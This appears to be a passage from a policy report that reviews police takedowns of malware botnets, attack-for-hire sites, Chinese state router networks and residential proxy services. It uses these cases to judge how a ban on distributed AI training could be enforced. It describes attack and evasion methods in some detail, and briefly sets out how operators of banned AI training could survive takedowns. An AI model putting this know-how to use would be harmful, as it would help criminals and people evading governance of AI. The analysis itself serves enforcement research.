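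Ife and colleagues consider whether this was retaliation, but also offer more mundane explanations. The police may have sinkholed the servers that controlled infected computers but missed the ones that delivered new copies of the malware. An arrest, an earlier British sinkhole and indictments had also given the operators plenty of warning. Dridex's activity fell from March onward, but the researchers could not establish why.

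In December 2015, police and security companies sinkholed and seized the servers of Dorkbot, a worm that installed other malware. Its network activity then dropped sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads hardly changed. Its operators had been moving their main delivery point between countries before the takedown, and continued afterwards. They also replaced nearly all of the malware's files every week, which probably made it harder for antivirus programs to recognize.

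The third family, Upatre, was a loader, a program that installs other malware. It mainly installed Dyre, a bank-fraud program whose operators were targeted by arrests and seizures in Moscow in November 2015. Upatre's activity then fell for about six weeks. By mid-April 2016, its operators had switched from delivering it through email services spread over many countries to using a single file-hosting service and domain names that were probably generated by a formula, like Conficker's. The researchers saw almost no downloads of Dyre, so they could not measure how the arrests affected it.

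Among these three cases, sinkholing alone produced no visible decline, while the operations that included seizures were followed by at least a temporary drop. Similarly, an earlier study of spam by Edwards and colleagues, which Ife and colleagues cite, found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that those with seizures worked best in the long run. But three cases without a comparison group cannot prove that the method caused the difference. The download records also cover how malware reached new computers and contain little about what already infected ones were doing. The researchers recommended that police watch operators before, during and after a takedown, and also attack the flow of money around malware.

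### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame's first public round came in May 2024 and followed much of this advice, although nothing suggests that the study inspired it. The operation focuses on the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. Ransomware groups often buy that access, so when police shut down only Emotet, its customers could turn to another supplier. Shutting down several suppliers in the same week leaves those customers fewer alternatives.

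The table lists the five main rounds. The server count for May 2024 comes from Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*, and the figures for November 2026 come from Otto (2026), *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. The remaining figures come from Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, on the police's own website. A dash means these sources give no figure.

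| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Action against people | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, SmokeLoader, TrickBot, Pikabot, Bumblebee | About 100 | — | 4 arrests, 8 summonses | — |
| May 2025 | DanaBot and successors to earlier targets | About 300 | 650 | 20 international arrest warrants | €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | — | 1 arrest | — |
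| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | — | €41 million restricted |
| November 2026 | StealC, Gootloader, CastleRAT | 235 | 257 | — | — |

The police expected operators to rebuild, and the May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first. German authorities also arranged to put 18 suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list, according to Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*. Publicly naming a suspect can make travel riskier and lets potential business partners know the person is wanted, though it doesn't bring the suspect out of a safe haven.

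Between the main rounds, police pursued customers and suppliers. SmokeLoader's operator, who used the name Superstar, sold access to infected computers and kept a database of buyers. Police seized the database and used it to find customers. They arrested or searched some and visited others to talk. The buyers' uses for the access included ransomware, spying through webcams and mining cryptocurrency. Police also shut down several cryptocurrency exchanges that criminals used to launder money. Greig (2026), in *DOJ*, adds that American authorities and their partners took down sites where malware authors tested their programs against real antivirus products.

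### The rounds of June and November 2026

The latest round ran from 15 to 19 June 2026, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). SocGholish infected people through hacked websites that offered a fake browser update. Police cleaned 14,971 of these sites, which belonged to restaurants, car repair shops and other ordinary businesses. But they found that criminals had obtained login details for 1.4 million websites, so anyone with those details could break in again unless the owners changed their passwords. The police link SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group they also hold responsible for Dridex. If they are right, the group was still active more than ten years after the operation that Ife and colleagues studied.

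In the same attack chain, Amadey got into a computer and could install other malware, and StealC extracted passwords. Microsoft linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May 2026 and acted against both together. The €41 million is a less certain success. Police called it a seizure in the headline of their announcement, but in the text they wrote that they had identified and flagged the cryptocurrency, which restricts its use.

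StealC was running again within five months. In November police took down another 102 of its servers. German investigators had traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that tolerates criminal customers) that the FBI had seized in October. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that police made no arrests, filed no charges and seized no cryptocurrency in this round. Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, said that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads for investigators.

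The same round targeted Gootloader, which criminals had used since 2018. They hacked WordPress websites, pushed them up the search results and offered visitors fake legal documents containing malware. Then they sold access to the infected computers to ransomware groups. Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers, and ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims caused about $28.8 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

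With court approval, the Justice Department and its partners removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized American domain names. The Dutch police (Politie) counted differently. Their *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports 14 servers taken down in the Netherlands, and 218 domains seized and 681 websites cleaned jointly with other countries. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security organization, worked with internet providers to find infected computers and notify their owners.

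Announcements like these are poor evidence of how much damage a round did. Otto first reports that police found credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims, while Martin reports 6.4 million credentials from just over 40,000 victims. Otto later mentions more than 6 million sets of credentials, which fits Martin's version. Even with a correct count of seized servers, we wouldn't know how many the operators still have or how soon they can replace the ones they lost.

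### The dispute over temporary disruption

Critics of takedowns can point to Emotet, TrickBot and now StealC. David Monnier of the security firm Team Cymru asked Dark Reading whether the industry was getting better or reliving "Groundhog Day". Michael DeBolt of Intel 471, another security firm, said many of the most capable groups work from places "where the West can't touch them". Operators may also learn from a takedown what they need to fix. Emotet came back with different encryption, and Upatre's operators changed how they delivered their malware.

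Yet neither Monnier nor DeBolt wants to stop takedowns. DeBolt argues that a group spends time, money and effort each time it rebuilds, even if it survives. Monnier thinks temporary takedowns are worthwhile if defenders get faster at them and attackers take longer to recover. A few botnets have also stayed down. Necurs, which spread GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and other malware, largely disappeared after Microsoft and the security firm Bitsight led an operation against it in March 2020.

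Emotet's accounts allow a rough estimate of the income it lost while offline. If the $10.5 million on that one platform was income, ten months offline would have cost the group over $4 million, almost nine times what it had spent on infrastructure in two years. The real loss could be much smaller, because some of the money may have been moved between the group's own accounts, and members may have earned money elsewhere. But the comparison suggests that the interruption hurt the operators far more than losing the servers did. Emotet's victims also benefited, since the botnet had accounted for 7% of attacks on organizations worldwide before the takedown.

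The results are mixed by Monnier's standard. Emotet took two years to investigate and was gone for ten months. Police returned to StealC after only five months, but by then its operators had set up at least 102 new servers. Neither side has published what these efforts cost, so outsiders can't tell which side is spending more.

Botnet operators may find it harder to rebuild customers' trust than to rebuild servers. SmokeLoader's customers learned that their supplier had kept a list of them and that the police now had it, which gives buyers a reason to be wary of the next supplier. The police encourage this distrust. heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* reported that in November 2025 they released an AI-generated film mocking the people behind Rhadamanthys. Operation Endgame's announcements show that encouraging distrust is part of the strategy, but they don't measure whether customers left.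 Researchers have better data on that from the market for attacks on websites.

Emotet's operators lost the computers the police cleaned and had to infect others, but a group that continued AI training after a ban could keep most of its progress. It could save copies of its model in several countries and, after losing its coordinator, resume from the latest copy once it had reconnected enough nodes. It would then lose time and a little recent work, but not the months of computation before that. Repeated takedowns could still make a long run impractical, particularly if police seized a list of contributors. Many contributors would probably have ordinary jobs and known addresses, and a police visit might deter them more than it deters a professional criminal.

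## Attack-for-hire sites: the best measurement of what a takedown does

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. A customer creates an account, enters the target's internet address and clicks a button. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, about $20 buys unlimited use, and an attack usually lasts five to ten minutes. Such an attack rarely brings down a major website, but it can disconnect a household or an unprotected server. Gamers use booters to knock opponents out of a match, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams. Operators often call their sites "stressers" and claim that customers are testing their own servers. Running or using a booter is illegal in most countries.

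Many booters rely on other people's badly configured servers. The booter sends these servers small requests with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This works with UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't check who is at the other end before sending data. Some booters use botnets instead.

### Why researchers can count these attacks

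Statistics on most crimes depend on victims reporting them, but researchers can observe booter attacks directly. They run honeypots, decoy servers that look useful to a booter. When a booter tries to use one in an attack, the honeypot records the victim's address without flooding the victim with replies.

About three-quarters of booters also advertise a running total of their attacks. Operators could inflate these totals, so *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier set of them for signs of faking. It excluded one booter that kept reporting multiples of 1,000, but the ten most active booters' figures varied as genuine counts do. The totals also dropped at the same times as the honeypot records.

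Vu and colleagues visited 207 booters every Monday for two years to copy their totals. They combined these with data from two honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and with attack alerts from customers of the network security company NETSCOUT. They also collected 1,704 posts from Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, and about 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

The researchers also collected data from the takedown itself. Police redirected the seized domains to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who logged every visit. They counted 1.8 million visits after removing search engines and other automated traffic. For the period before the seizures, and for sites the police had not seized, they used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. These estimates closely followed their own counts.

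Some of the researchers had also helped the police by testing booters and ranking the largest ones. This gave them a stake in the operation, though their findings are not especially favorable to it.

### The sites came back, but most visitors did not

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

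Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 returned under new names, half of them within 19 hours. Most changed little more than the ending of the domain name. After the May seizures, all 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. But the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. Some operators had prepared in advance. When the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, one operator already had a spare, registered that June. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found it among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure.

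Operators may also have begun to move out of reach. American companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in December 2022, and Namecheap alone had registered 40 of the 49. In May the American share was 69%. The May group had only 13 domains, so the drop could be chance, but an operator can easily choose a foreign registrar.

The replacement sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Customers had to find the new address, and often had to open a new account because many operators had erased their records for safety. A popular directory of attack-for-hire sites shut itself down after the December seizures, so customers who didn't follow the right Telegram channels had trouble finding a working site.

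About a quarter of the 653,000 internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried more than one seized site, so at least that share of users probably knew of several booters. The researchers could not see how many went straight to a booter the police had missed. Few visitors took precautions, as about 2% of visits came through public proxies and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

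Some visits to the seized domains came from other booters' computers, because small booters often resell attacks from larger ones and pass on their customers' orders automatically. Ten suppliers received 97% of the automated orders. These orders fell by about 80% within a week, but one customer, probably a reseller, was still sending them months later, apparently without noticing that the supplier had gone.

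### How far attacks fell

A simple comparison of attacks before and after the seizures would be misleading because the number of attacks changes with the seasons and over the years. Vu and colleagues therefore estimated how many attacks to expect each week without a takedown. In simplified form, their model is:

log(μ_t) = a + c·t + s_month + b₁·D_t + b₂·M_t + b₃·X_t

Here μ_t is the expected number of attacks in week t, a is a constant, c is the long-term trend and s_month is the usual difference for that month. D_t equals 1 during the weeks affected by the December 2022 seizures and 0 otherwise. M_t and X_t work the same way for May 2023 and for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Each b gives a percentage change of e^b − 1, so a value of −0.5 means 39% fewer attacks than otherwise expected.

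The table converts the published coefficients into percentages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05). TCP attacks use a protocol that checks the connection first, and booters account for a smaller share of them.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | December 2022 | May 2023 | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
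| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

The researchers conclude that the December seizures reduced attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. Attacks then returned to their earlier level and in some records exceeded it. Two booters that together accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, but the lost business went mostly to small new sites.

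Even the December figures may overstate the takedown's effect. In Hopscotch and in NETSCOUT's UDP records, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. AmpPot and the booters' own totals show no significant fall that Christmas, which suggests that the seizures made a difference a year later. The researchers treat their December estimate as an upper bound on the combined effect of the takedown and the holidays. They also chose the length of each affected period partly by testing which fitted the data best, which can make an effect look clearer than it is.

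The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the records. The honeypot figures are too noisy to rule out an effect, and AmpPot's best estimate was a fall of a third. But NETSCOUT's UDP records and the booters' own totals are more precise, and their 95% confidence intervals rule out a fall of much more than 10%.

None of these sources covers every attack. The two honeypot networks record only attacks that exploit UDP, and NETSCOUT's customers may get no alert for a short, weak attack. There was also no comparable group of countries or booters that the operation left alone.

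### Why the repeated action achieved less

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 closed for good, but none of the 11 seized in May did. The most likely explanation is that the December seizures had already driven out the least committed operators. Nine of the 11 May sites belonged to people who had lost a domain before and rebuilt within months.

The May operation also hit fewer than a quarter as many booters as the first, and it had no Christmas lull to add to its effect. The study therefore doesn't show whether repetition itself weakens a takedown, or whether a second operation as large as the first would have failed. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may remove only weakly committed operators, or that driving out the rest may take more rounds.

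Collier and colleagues estimated that seizing 15 domains in December 2018, together with three arrests, cut attacks by 32% for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier study, estimated that attacks recovered after about six weeks. By either estimate, seizing more than three times as many domains in 2022 did not keep attacks down for longer.

Police enforcing a limit on AI training should therefore not expect every round of takedowns to remove the same share of a network. The first round might drive away many casual contributors and leave a smaller group that is harder to discourage.

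The researchers still favor repeated seizures. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary for general readers, they argue that even a brief fall in attacks is worthwhile during school holidays. They would also count it as a success if teenagers stopped using booters casually and only determined criminals still used them.

### What arrests and warnings added

In 2022 and 2023 police combined seizures with arrests, online ads and fake booters, so Vu and colleagues could not measure how much each contributed. Collier and colleagues had more separate events to compare, and found that news of convictions and sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. The seizure of Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and the arrest of its alleged administrators in April 2018 cut attacks by about 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a month, presumably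 in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

In October 2016 Hack Forums, a private website, closed the section where booters advertised, after its owner had spoken to an FBI agent by phone. Attacks then fell by 30% and stayed lower for 13 weeks, the longest fall in the study. The timing makes a link plausible, but the researchers are cautious about cause and effect because they first looked for unusual drops in the data and then matched them to known events.

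An ad campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) came closer to a controlled test. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search ads warning people in the United Kingdom who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The ads cost only a few thousand pounds. While they ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed within months of the campaign's end. Vu and colleagues report that similar ads elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

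Before the December 2022 seizures, the NCA also set up fake booters. People who registered received a warning that the service was illegal, and officers visited a few of them. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months but were almost inactive after a busy first week. Their main purpose was to make customers wonder whether the next booter also belonged to the police, much as Operation Endgame tries to spread distrust among buyers of malware.

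This pressure seems to have had some effect. Weekly messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. Forum users expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier, although there were few such posts. Two operators openly gave up and offered their domains or source code for sale.

An online experiment in *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) suggests that police could also do damage by making a service unreliable. The experiment tested attacks on a market's ratings and on its deliveries. Disrupting only some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings.

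### The waves since 2024

In December 2024 the authorities seized another 27 domains, and American prosecutors charged two people, according to the Justice Department's *2 Defendants Charged in U.S. Courts as Part of Global Crackdown*. The security company Vercara recorded 36% fewer attacks that month than in November, and its *Infrastructure Trends and Traffic Insights* links the fall to the operation. But the figure covers only Vercara's customers and isn't adjusted for seasonal changes. DigiCert's *2025 DDoS Biannual Report*, from the same business, gives a larger fall of 84% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, but some of that came from a change in the company's own alert settings. NETSCOUT's *2H 2025 Threat Report* (2026) still counted more than eight million DDoS attacks worldwide in the second half of 2025, including many unrelated to booters.

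In May 2025 American authorities seized nine domains and Polish police arrested four booter administrators. Several of the four had run sites that American authorities seized in earlier operations, according to the Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, so those seizures had not made them quit.

The next wave focused much more on customers. In April 2026, 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent over 75,000 warning emails and letters to users, according to Europol figures in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. The authorities also bought search ads again. This would be a far larger test of warnings than the NCA's campaign, but nobody seems to have published a study like Vu and colleagues' on the effect of this wave or any other since 2024.

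In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, an attack-for-hire site with more than 550,000 users. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that the department had already seized one of the site's domains in 2022. The department declined to tell him whether anyone had been arrested this time.

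## Router networks run for states: KV-botnet and Raptor Train

Police can threaten a booter's operator with prison and frighten away the customers, but neither method does much against hackers who work for a government. KV-botnet and Raptor Train were networks of hijacked home and office equipment that hid break-ins by hackers whom American officials describe as sponsored by the Chinese state. The FBI disrupted KV-botnet in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and Raptor Train in September 2024, but announced no arrests in either case.

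### What KV-botnet was for

The hackers behind KV-botnet, a group that security companies call Volt Typhoon, sent their traffic through routers in American homes and small offices because an American power company might notice a login from an address in China. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, sworn on 6 December 2023, the routers passed encrypted traffic among themselves, so a victim saw only a connection from a router, often one in its own area. The malware could also download a program that gave the hackers a direct encrypted connection to any router they chose.

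The group used this cover to reach energy and telecommunications companies and organizations in the US Pacific territory of Guam, according to *KV Botnet Activity*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalog of hacking methods. Microsoft judged that Volt Typhoon wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The vast majority of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers no longer issued security patches, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

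Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, made the botnet public on 13 December 2023. It described a KV cluster, which carried the hackers' traffic, and a JDY cluster, which scanned the internet for vulnerable systems. On 5 December it had seen a wave of infections hit more than 170 NetGear ProSAFE devices. A judge in Texas signed the first warrant against the botnet on 6 December, under a rule that lets one court approve remote searches of hacked computers across the country.

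### Commands that a restart could undo

The FBI found the infected routers by using the botnet's commands. It sent a request that only the KV malware would answer, and each infected router returned its own address and the addresses of the nodes that controlled it. The FBI then sent a command that deleted the malware from infected routers in the United States. It had tested this command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet.

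Deleting the malware left the original flaw open, so the hackers could have infected the same router again within minutes. The FBI therefore sent more commands to block traffic to the botnet's command servers and a type of incoming traffic that only the malware used. Any remaining malware could communicate only with itself. Another command stopped the program that gave the hackers their direct connection. The FBI installed no software of its own and left any other malware on the routers alone.

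Restarting a router removed all of these blocks. It also removed the KV malware, so a cleaned router that was restarted had no malware but could be infected again. The blocks were temporary partly by design. The FBI was altering the property of people who had done nothing wrong, so it had promised the court "limited, reversible steps", and owners could undo the changes by restarting. A lasting repair would have needed a patch that the manufacturers no longer supplied, and the FBI advised owners to replace the routers.

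The operators seem to have fought back. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reports a spike in activity around the time of the lab's first publication, which the lab interprets as a significant effort to resist the takedown.

Reports of a later comeback are harder to assess. SecurityWeek reported that the security company SecurityScorecard noticed a resurgence in September 2024, in a cluster called JDYFJ that routed traffic covertly through Cisco, NetGear and MikroTik devices. Cyber Daily added that Volt Typhoon may have compromised about 30% of the Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers that SecurityScorecard observed over 37 days. That figure doesn't measure the rebuilding, because the 37 days appear to run from 1 December 2023 to 7 January 2024, when the takedown was in progress.

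Lumen's Black Lotus Labs examined the botnet again in June 2026. *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* describes the KV cluster as largely defunct since the disclosure and takedown, but the JDY cluster survived. It shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024 and then grew to more than 1,500, most of them in the United States. It once consisted entirely of the two Cisco models but now includes equipment from at least seven manufacturers.

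SecurityScorecard may have been watching this surviving cluster, since the name and the Cisco models match, although it described a network for hiding traffic and Black Lotus Labs described a scanner. Either way, the takedown seems to have disabled the main network hiding the hackers' traffic without stopping the search for new victims.

### Raptor Train's three tiers

Black Lotus Labs came across Raptor Train, which dated back to May 2020, in mid-2023 while investigating other compromised routers. The lab's *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024) describes the botnet's three tiers. The bottom tier consisted of hacked routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. Rented servers in the second tier infected new devices, delivered the malware and passed on orders. The operators worked from a third tier of management servers, using a control program they called Sparrow.

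Sparrow had separate accounts for people who ran tasks, looked after the infected devices, administered the system or managed the collection of software flaws. Black Lotus Labs concluded that a team of specialists ran the botnet. The operators used it to scan and probably attack military, government, university, telecommunications and defense organizations, mainly in the United States and Taiwan.

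An infected device stayed active for only about 17 days on average. The malware ran in memory and usually disappeared when the device restarted, but the operators had so many vulnerable devices to choose from that they rarely tried to make it last. To keep 30,000 devices active, they needed about 1,700 infections a day, some of them repeat infections of the same equipment. Cleaning every device once would have removed little more than the botnet lost every two or three weeks anyway, so defenders had to prevent the operators from infecting replacements to stop it.

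Black Lotus Labs counted active devices and command servers over four years:

| Period | Active devices | Command servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | — | 1–5 |
| Mid-2023 | Over 60,000 at the peak | 11 |
| Early 2024 | Under 10,000 | 30 |
| Summer 2024 | About 30,000 | About 60 |

The researchers saw more infected devices each time the operators added command servers. Over the longer run, though, the number of servers grew while the botnet shrank from its peak. The botnet had roughly 5,500 devices per command server in mid-2023 and 500 a year later, so losing one server probably mattered much less to the operators by then.

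The devices found their command servers through domain names, and from June 2023 most of these names were under one domain, w8510.com. So many devices looked it up that by August 2024 it had entered two public lists of the million most popular domains. Some security tools automatically trust the domains on such lists, so the botnet's size may have helped hide it.

### How flow records reveal a network

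Lumen runs a large internet backbone, which carries traffic between other companies' networks. Its flow records can therefore show connections between a household and a server even if neither is a Lumen customer. A single flow record from a hacked camera reveals little, so researchers must compare many to find a botnet. The records usually include the port, a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine the traffic is for.

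The easiest pattern to spot is many different devices contacting the same server. Over two months in mid-2023, more than 60,000 addresses connected to one Raptor Train delivery server, mostly on ports between 30000 and 33000. The addresses belonged to cameras, video recorders and routers from several manufacturers. Such devices have no ordinary reason to contact the same rented server.

Researchers can then look for other servers that the same devices contact. Raptor Train's devices reached their command servers on port 443, which encrypted websites also use, so the port alone would not have distinguished this traffic. But the command servers also received connections on port 34125 from a small group of management servers. An investigator can therefore trace the network from the devices to the servers they share, and from there to the machines that manage those servers, without reading any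 messages.

The timing of connections distinguished the operators' manual work from automated activity. Connections on port 34125 continued day and night because Sparrow was automatically collecting logs and sending commands. The operators also logged in to the servers by hand, and Black Lotus Labs saw those sessions only from Monday to Friday during Chinese working hours.

Once researchers know some of the command servers, they can recognize replacements. The operators changed most servers after about 75 days, but each new one still had to communicate with the same kinds of devices and the same managers. Lumen, which sells this kind of detection, points out that although a new server has no reputation, researchers can link its behavior to earlier campaigns.

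Besides traffic data, Black Lotus Labs had samples of the malware, a copy of Sparrow and public scans of the internet, which showed that the command servers used similar encryption certificates. The researchers still often struggled to tell what the operators were using the devices for, because home equipment produces so much other traffic. Finding AI training in flow records would likewise depend on how much its traffic stands out.

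The count from flow records was also uncertain. The FBI's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), an advisory written with other agencies, puts the botnet at over 260,000 devices in June 2024, several times Lumen's figure for that summer. The operators' database held 1.2 million records of current and former victims.

Part of the gap may come from counting over different periods, but the two sources' counts also differ in where the devices were. Black Lotus Labs found the most in the United States, followed by Taiwan, Vietnam and Brazil. Taiwan isn't among the 19 countries the FBI lists, and the FBI counted only about 800 devices in all of South America. So Black Lotus Labs was probably not just seeing a smaller sample of the same population.

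### From working hours to a company

Working hours are weak evidence of who runs a botnet. Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a careful team could work another country's hours to mislead investigators. Black Lotus Labs also found that Sparrow's code had comments and menus in Chinese, and that the targets and methods resembled those of Flax Typhoon, a hacking group already linked to the Chinese state. It concluded that Flax Typhoon was the likely operator.

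The FBI also named a company, Integrity Technology Group of Beijing. The operators had managed the botnet from IP addresses on China Unicom's Beijing network. Somebody had used the same addresses to reach other systems involved in break-ins at American organizations, and the FBI matched those break-ins to Flax Typhoon. The control program was labeled "KRLab", one of the company's main public brands, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

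The company was publicly traded and let customers log in to the program and control infected devices. The brand and the shared addresses are much stronger evidence than a work schedule. A judge issued a warrant based on this evidence, but a warrant requires only probable cause, and the evidence has not been tested at trial.

### The takedown of September 2024

With court approval, the FBI took control of the operators' servers and sent commands that disabled the malware on the devices. French authorities and Black Lotus Labs helped, and Lumen blocked traffic across its network to the botnet's known servers.

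The operators noticed while this was happening. FBI Director Christopher Wray said they flooded the FBI's servers with traffic and tried to move the botnet to new servers, according to The Record. The FBI withstood the attack and found the new servers within hours. Wray believed the operators then realized whom they were up against, and he said they destroyed the new servers and abandoned the botnet.

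If his account is right, the takedown worked because investigators had prepared. Black Lotus Labs had followed the botnet for more than a year, so they knew what a replacement server would look like. Raptor Train's operators had a few hours to rebuild, whereas Emotet's had ten months out of sight. But the account comes from the agency that ran the operation, and Wray expected the hackers to return in some form, calling the takedown "one round in a much longer fight", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

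### Have state-run networks shrunk?

The FBI used similar methods against other state hackers. In January 2024 it neutralized a network of hundreds of routers used by a Russian military intelligence unit, according to the Justice Department. From August 2024 it removed PlugX, a program for stealing files, from Windows computers. The FBI believes the Chinese government paid the group behind PlugX.

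PlugX spread through USB sticks. The version the FBI targeted could contact only one command server, whose address was written into the program. French police gained access to that server, so when an infected American computer contacted it, they and the FBI could command the malware to delete itself.

This cleanup had a more lasting effect on each machine than the one for KV-botnet, because the command also deleted the files and settings that restarted PlugX. The operation still took months, since a computer could receive the command only when it contacted the server. By December 2024 thousands of addresses had received it. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an agent asked for a ninth warrant because many computers were still infected.

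Later evidence suggests that the takedowns haven't discouraged governments from using other people's equipment. In the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were breaking into the large backbone routers of telecommunications companies and altering them to keep long-term access. Defenders rely on flow records from such companies to find botnets, so these break-ins could also make botnets harder to investigate.

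In 2026 security agencies from ten countries warned that most Chinese state-sponsored groups now use networks of compromised devices, according to TechRadar's *China-nexus cyber actors are turning routers and IoT infrastructure into covert botnets*. One example is the revived JDY botnet, whose operators hide behind the anonymity network Tor and mostly scan networks belonging to the US military and related organizations. When a flaw in Fortinet security equipment became public, they quickly increased their scans for it, apparently to find devices that were still unpatched.

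No public count covers all these networks, so we can't tell whether the total number of hijacked devices has fallen. Defenders did put Raptor Train out of action, and it was far larger than JDY. But Chinese state hackers now routinely use such networks, and JDY grew after a takedown of its sister cluster.

### What enforcement can reach

Governments that cannot arrest an operator can still act against whatever the operator uses abroad. Most of Raptor Train's command servers were in the United States, Singapore, Britain, Japan and South Korea, where authorities could pursue the companies that rented them out. Many of the management servers were in Hong Kong or mainland China, but the FBI could still describe the database and program code stored on them.

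Integrity Technology Group's business made it easier to punish than a secret military unit. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025. Sanctions can hurt a listed company that wants foreign customers or suppliers, but its staff keep their skills, code and knowledge of software flaws. They can keep working for as long as the Chinese government is willing to pay them.

A banned AI training run protected by a government would be harder to disrupt than these botnets in one important respect, because it wouldn't need chips in any particular country. Hackers want routers in the United States because traffic from them looks local to American victims, so they can't replace cleaned routers with ones in their own country. If other governments disconnected every node on their own territory, the training run would lose those nodes' computing power, but it could continue on chips in the country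 protecting it.

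## Residential proxy networks: 911 S5, IPIDEA, NetNut and XCPE

The hackers behind KV-botnet and Raptor Train had their own networks of hijacked equipment, but anyone can rent similar cover from a residential proxy company, which sells the use of home internet connections by the gigabyte. Customers include fraudsters, government hackers, and businesses that copy text and images from websites, often to train AI models. These businesses use home connections because many sites block such requests from data centers.

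Some of the sellers are registered companies with outside investors. They pay app developers to recruit devices, and some device owners have agreed to take part. In legal form, these sellers are therefore closer to decentralized AI training projects than ordinary botnets are, although the training projects are lawful.

### How a television becomes an exit point

A proxy company needs its code running in millions of homes. It usually offers the code to app developers as a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component they can add to a game or video player. IPIDEA, a proxy company based in China, marketed four of these kits and paid the developers who used them, according to SC Media.

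When the app runs, the component contacts a first-tier server, sends it information about the device and receives the addresses of second-tier servers. It then checks those servers regularly for work. When a paying customer requests a web page, a second-tier server passes the request to the device, which fetches the page and sends it back. The website records an IP address that a consumer internet provider issued to a household, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining residential proxy*.

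Cheap television boxes suit proxy companies because owners leave them plugged in and online. In BadBox 2.0, a related botnet, some devices left the factory with the code, some downloaded it from a command server when first switched on, and others got it when their owners installed an app from an unofficial store (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). BadBox 2.0 had infected more than 10 million devices by July 2025, when Google sued its operators in a New York federal court (Google, *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, 2025).

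### The arrest behind 911 S5

911 S5 recruited Windows computers through free VPN programs, which people install to hide their internet address. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* says that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, spread malware through programs such as MaskVPN and DewVPN and through services that bundled it with pirated software. From 2014 to July 2022, the infected computers appeared under more than 19 million addresses, but prosecutors gave the number of computers only as "millions".

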